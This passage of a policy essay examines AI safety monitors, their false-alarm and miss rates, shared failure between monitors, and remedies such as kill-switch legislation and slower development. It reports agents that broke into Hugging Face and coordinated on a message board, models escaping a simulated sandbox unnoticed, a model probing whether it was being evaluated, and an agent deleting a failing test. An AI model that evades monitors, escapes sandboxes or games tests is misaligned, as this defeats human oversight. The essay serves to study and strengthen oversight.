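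An outside test found much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 128 scenarios based on routine jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. The safeguard let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because the tool allows some kinds automatically. The classifier also missed 70% of the actions that it checked and should have stopped. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors.

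The results differ so much partly because the tests differ. A classifier can easily recognise a command to delete a whole database, but it is harder to decide whether the instruction "clean up the old files" covers a particular folder.

### One harmful run in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and one of them is truly harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds excellent, but 0.1% of 99,999 is about 100 false alarms a day. The chance that any one alert is real is:

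*0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%*

A monitor that caught every harmful run would hardly change this figure. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real | Staff time at 30 minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 101 | 1% | About 50 hours |
| 99% | 0.01% | 11 | 9% | About 5.5 hours |
| 88% | 0.005% | 6 | 16% | About 3 hours |

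With 101 alerts a day, duty staff would receive one every 14 minutes. A single post, staffed around the clock, could deal with 48 of them. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the other 53 would end in a pause because nobody had shown that they were false. The company would have to hire more people or accept dozens of needless pauses every day.

The cost of a default stop depends on what each halt interrupts. With the earlier figures of $10,000 for a needless halt and $990,000 for a real fault, halting on every alert would waste about $1 million a day and prevent about $980,000 of harm, so the company would lose slightly. If a needless halt costs only $100, as it might for a small test, the waste falls to $10,000 a day and the default stop is clearly worthwhile. If it costs $100,000, the waste rises to $10 million a day.

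A second automatic check can remove most of the false alarms. The quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The last row of the table applies the same proportional changes to the example. Duty staff would have only six alerts a day to investigate, but the monitor would miss 12% of harmful runs instead of 1%.

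False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, a run of 500 checked actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic therefore lets the run continue after a block. The agent receives a refusal and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the tool asks a person to take over, or ends the process if it is running without a person. A single classifier mistake rarely triggers this default stop, but an agent that means to do harm also gets more than one attempt.

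People who review a monitor's alerts can filter out false alarms, but they can't catch the harmful runs it misses. They can also dismiss real alerts, as OpenAI's duty staff did on 27 June 2026. If the monitor catches 99% of harmful runs and staff recognise 57% of those, together they stop only 56% of harmful runs. The 57% is the rate at which the advanced programmers fixed defects.

Misses are also very hard to count. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful run in every 10 million, so auditors who read 1,000 unflagged runs would almost certainly find none. Companies instead test their monitors on invented attacks, but the result can depend on which attacks they use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks,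 depending on the method used to generate them.

### Shared failure

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 1% when their errors are unrelated, but still 10% when they have exactly the same weaknesses.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that one frontier AI agent is typically used to monitor another. This makes shared weaknesses a concern. Models from the same company often have similar training data and methods, so if one wrongly treats an action as reasonable, the other may approve it too. It is unclear how often this happens with real agents.

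In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused just six of those, or 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Perhaps the commands the classifier rated harmless also looked harmless to people. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

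Checks that use different information are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a wrong decision. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning can reveal bad intentions behind innocent-looking actions. A fixed spending limit applies however anyone judges the agent's actions or reasoning.

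### Systems that are harder to monitor

A monitor may make more errors when the company replaces the model it watches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make AI systems monitorable. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

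Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although its evidence for this is indirect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote openly about wanting to cheat, but later agents may give a monitor less warning.

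*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to escape from a simulated sandbox without raising an alarm. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. It may therefore behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes published error rates harder to trust.

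### Reasons not to press the button

In the example with 100 false alarms for every real one, an engineer who halts the agents on every alert will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Colleagues notice the work lost to each mistaken halt. When the engineer is right, the harm never happens, so there may be no evidence that the halt was needed.

Duty staff can be reluctant to stop even in an obvious emergency. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Two connected platforms kept producing after the fire began, which helped feed it. The public inquiry found that their managers had been reluctant to take responsibility for shutting down production.

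Punishing people who fail to intervene can leave them responsible for a task that few people could do well. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin regards the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that nearly always works, and says the driver became a "liability sponge" for faults in the system's design.

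Htin also describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Duty staff in a similar position may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which will often be to follow the machine.

### Drills and protection from blame

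Protection from punishment can make people much more willing to report problems. Denmark introduced this protection in 2001 for air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase gave managers better information, but it does not prove that flying became safer.

Drills have improved performance in real emergencies. In a 2008 study, Diane Wayne and colleagues compared how well hospital doctors followed the recommended steps when a patient's heart stopped. Teams whose leaders had practised on a simulator followed 68% of the steps, while other teams followed 44%.

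Drills can also become too predictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded quickly and correctly to emergencies presented as in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same kinds of emergency came as a surprise. Htin recommends training overseers on how an AI system fails as well as how it works. For AI duty staff, that could include unannounced night drills and faults that nobody has rehearsed.

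Companies can also plant harmless fake faults in real work and tell staff afterwards whether they caught them. Airports, for example, add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. Planting faults makes them less rare and lets managers measure how many of them staff miss. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the rest, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the tool, and participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

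### What practised people can add

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why human review may add little at the speed AI agents work. When agents produce more than people can check, reviewers trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex and gradually lose the skills to judge it. This can go on for a long time before any visible failure. The testers' refusals would have added only 0.6 percentage points to Anthropic's classifier, which supports this view.

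The World Economic Forum article agrees that overseers lose skill when an AI system does the work for them, but argues for keeping them in practice. It recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot, and that they be required to show they can overrule it. The advanced programmers' better results fit this argument, although skill was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the programmers may explain the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

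The evidence against human reviewers is strongest for quick approvals in large numbers, while the evidence for them comes from longer reviews of a few cases. A participant who found a hidden defect typically needed about 11 minutes for one small piece of code. Duty staff have time for such a review when the harm time is 133 minutes, but not when it is ten minutes and the alert has already taken five.

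Companies would do better to have automated safeguards check individual actions, and to give people only a few alerts, enough time to assess them, and clear authority to halt the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests grouping related actions into one review and having reviewers record their own view before they read the agent's recommendation.

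## Can the upper layers be made faster, or AI systems slower?

Companies and governments that don't want to hand control down can make the upper layers respond faster, or slow AI systems so those layers have enough time. Limits on a running system lengthen an incident's harm time. Slower development gives people more time to revise rules before new models make them outdated, but it doesn't help during an incident.

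| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Time to decide, from months or years to days | Harms that are over within hours |
| Rules that a regulator can update | Time to revise a limit | Incidents already under way |
| Inspectors inside companies | Time to detect and escalate | Whether anyone acts on the warning |
| Board committees | The wait for a meeting | What the directors know |
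| AI tools for regulators | Time to read and understand the evidence | Evidence that nobody collected |
| Limits on speed and on the number of agents | The harm time | Damage from a single action |
| Staged release | How many people a fault reaches before anyone notices | Faults inside the company before release |
| Waiting periods and slower training | How long a rule stays up to date | Incidents with today's models |

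### The kill-switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. But a draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself connected its agents with the breach.

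The power would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and find that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
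- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires actual damage, so the Secretary could sometimes step in before anyone was hurt. The order would have to be proportionate, and could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down completely. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

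| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The Secretary decides whether to issue an order | None |
| The company obeys | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary answers | Five days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

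The Secretary could act sooner if news of the incident came from another source. Three officials would still have to confer first, which would be too slow to stop harm that occurs within minutes, and probably harm that occurs within a few hours. The power would be most useful against harm that continues for weeks, or against a company that refuses to stop a system it knows to be dangerous. Refusing an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

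The bill would probably not have covered the breach of July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so it would probably exclude this model even if an official argued that the test ended when the agents escaped.

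The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked a similar Republican bill in September. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation.

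Giella also reports an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He says AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. OpenAI's agents did seize computers, but the late detection in July supports his preference for monitoring.

### Mistakes and abuse

Shutting down a popular model would interrupt every business that depends on it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises. Suppose a shutdown would cost users $500 million and the harm it might prevent is $1 billion. By the calculation duty staff use to decide when to halt, the Secretary should order a shutdown only if the danger is more than 33% likely to be real. If throttling the model would prevent the same harm at a cost of $20 million, a 2% chance that the danger is real would be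 enough to justify throttling.

Having milder measures available therefore matters as much as the speed of the order. The bill directs the department to consider a graduated system, in which a company might throttle a model, disable one of its capabilities, or move essential work to a backup or an earlier version.

An official could also abuse the power. "Loss of control" could describe many ordinary faults, such as a coding agent deleting a failing test to make its program look finished, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. A company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, and the order has no expiry date. Judges can overturn the order, but the bill sets no deadline for them, and the company may lose customers before they rule. The bill also exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws, which would make it harder for outsiders to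 judge whether an order was justified.

Emergency powers often last longer than expected. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president renewed it. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that such powers lapse unless the legislature extends them by larger and larger majorities, rising to 80%. Because only the first decision needs to be fast, an AI law could similarly let the Secretary act alone for a few days and require a court or Congress to approve anything longer.

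### Rules that change without a new law

Legislatures can save years by letting a regulator update the details of a law. The kill-switch bill would have the department revise its definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that number itself, and the Parliament and the member states then have three months to object.

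Faster rulemaking leaves less time for consultation. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments for a month or two, and then respond. The kill-switch bill allows 90 days for its first rules, but the fastest of the 16 rules the GAO examined took about a year, so the department might have to consult after the rule took effect. A hospital that uses AI companies' models may not have lawyers who can respond at short notice, as those companies do.

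Adaptive rules also need a regulator who understands the subject well enough to choose each new limit. At the current rate of progress, even a limit that is revised yearly needs a tenfold safety margin, so the law should let the regulator tighten it between revisions.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

California's SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year, but only lawmakers can change it. OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until the governor signed it, asked lawmakers on 21 August 2026 to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

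A duty to monitor would address detection, the slowest part of OpenAI's response in July, which a shorter reporting deadline would not have changed.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to secure, which suggests the change had not been made in time. California adopted two laws on AI audits in September, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until January 2029 to set up its register of auditors.

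State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower SB 53 was a mistake.

Stricter duties could also protect large companies from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI says its new safeguards have been costly and have delayed research. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so this objection would be much stronger if California lowered that threshold.

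### Inspectors inside companies

An inspector who works inside a company can learn of a problem on the same day as its staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after at most seven years so they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. At a Senate hearing that month, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended making such evaluations compulsory, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

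Rosenbacke and colleagues object that access alone makes someone an evaluator rather than a supervisor. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and then to freezing a product or blocking a dividend. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would pay into a common fund and an independent body would use it to employ the supervisors. A supervisor could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a sandbox.

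An inspector at OpenAI could have heard about the agents' message board on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Even if the inspector had judged it harmless, as the duty staff did, a written requirement to report such findings upward could have alerted the leaders before they restarted the tests. This remedy has limits, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and still acted too late.

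### Board committees and regulators' own AI

A board can act between meetings. Under Delaware law, which applies to many large American companies because they are registered there, directors can act without meeting if they all agree in writing, and can delegate most of their powers to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can delay a model's release. A committee on call could reduce an average wait of 23 days to a few hours, though it would first have to hear about the problem, and fewer directors would examine the evidence.

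Regulators can save time by automating their analysis. After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC and the futures regulator took almost five months to produce their full report. In 2013 the SEC began using MIDAS, a system that collects about a billion trading records a day, so its staff no longer have to assemble that data after each disruption.

AI models could do something similar with the records of AI agents, but they would make mistakes. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach used an OpenAI model to read most of the agents' records and found errors in its work. A regulator who based an order on such an analysis would have to defend it in court. Regulators could reasonably use AI to choose which records officials read first, and have the officials check the evidence behind any order themselves.

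### Slowing a running system

Limiting how fast agents act can return a decision to people. In the earlier example, lockouts doubled every 20 minutes and the harm time was 133 minutes, too short for executives who needed four hours. If the company slowed its agents until lockouts doubled every 72 minutes, the harm time would be about eight hours, and the executives could respond in half that time. But all the agents' other work would also take 3.6 times as long.

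Companies can also limit how many agents run at once. This reduces the total rate of damage, and it reduces agents' opportunities to coordinate by an even larger proportion. Halving the number of agents removes about three-quarters of the possible pairs. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, while 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board during the Hugging Face incident, form 719,400.

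Neither limit helps when one action does all the damage. The PocketOS deletion needed only one command, so a limit of one command an hour would not have stopped it.

Staged release means giving a new model to a small group of users before everyone else. OpenAI sent its excessively flattering update to all users within about a day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If it had limited the update to 1% of them until it found the fault, about 5 million people would have been exposed. After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages.

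The first group has to be large enough for the fault to appear. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of users, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* users is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of at least one case. Someone must also recognise it as a fault. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but those users liked being flattered. Staged release also does not protect against a model that causes harm during internal tests.

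### Slowing development

In November 2026, Anthropic announced two steps to slow its own development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for an industry slowdown. One step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No incident prompted the delay.

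Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep each new model from helping to build the next one faster than people can check either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

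Critics doubt that these steps will gain much time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

The waiting period would probably delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by weeks or months rather than years. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate.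 It assumes six more generations of models, so the waits would add up to only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

These forecasts all depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but they can be compared with how long institutions take to act. The 14-day wait itself is shorter than the average 23-day wait for a board meeting. After the flash crash, the SEC took about five weeks to approve trading halts for individual shares, so 37 days might be enough for a regulator that already has the power to act. A delay of 126 days would have been long enough for the final passage of the Illinois law, but an ordinary EU law takes about a year and a half.

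A one-time delay also helps less than slower development. If every model arrives six weeks late, each existing rule lasts six weeks longer. If development ran at half its current speed, METR's time horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. A regulator who reviewed a limit once a year would then need a margin of about threefold instead of tenfold, and would get that benefit every year.

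### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. An independent body would decide beforehand what counts as a complete review.

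Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and one team needs five months to review each. The team finishes its first review five months after that model is ready, but its fifth review ends nine months after the fifth model is ready, when two newer models already exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished work like this review debt. A second team would clear this backlog, so if reviewing a model takes longer than training it, that does not necessarily mean the company has lost control.

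The numbers give boards and regulators an early measurement of whether review is falling behind, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. Companies would also publish a rule about which checks must be complete before the next major step, and breaking it would be visible even if no law made it binding.

A company that did all this itself could manipulate both numbers by starting the first clock late or defining an easy review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep the clocks and record open questions alongside the results. A review that finishes on time can still be wrong.

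### The competition objection

A company that slows down alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same worry applies between countries. Roll Call quotes several Republican senators who argued at the September hearing that the United States must not fall behind China.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow AI development on their own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling its pace.

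A law could require every American developer to observe the same waiting period, much as the SEC imposed the same trading halts on every exchange. No company would then lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but Steven Adler, a former employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions.

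The objection is weaker against measures that don't slow research. Publishing the two clocks reveals how a company makes decisions, but not how its models work. Limits on deployed agents have a commercial cost, because customers may prefer a faster product, but a company can reserve the limits for tasks where a fault would be expensive.

Foreign competition is harder to address with a national law. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the lead is six months and a 60-day wait delays American developers by 126 days, about two months of it remain. Several years of slower development would eliminate it.

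SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown in June 2026. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this would require American and Chinese companies to act under the same conditions, and the call is also part of a strategy that strengthens Anthropic's market position. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted mutual checks before, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But a training run is easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count.

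Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that pacing that added even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, so he wants a pause now and a serious attempt at an agreement with China. If that failed, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
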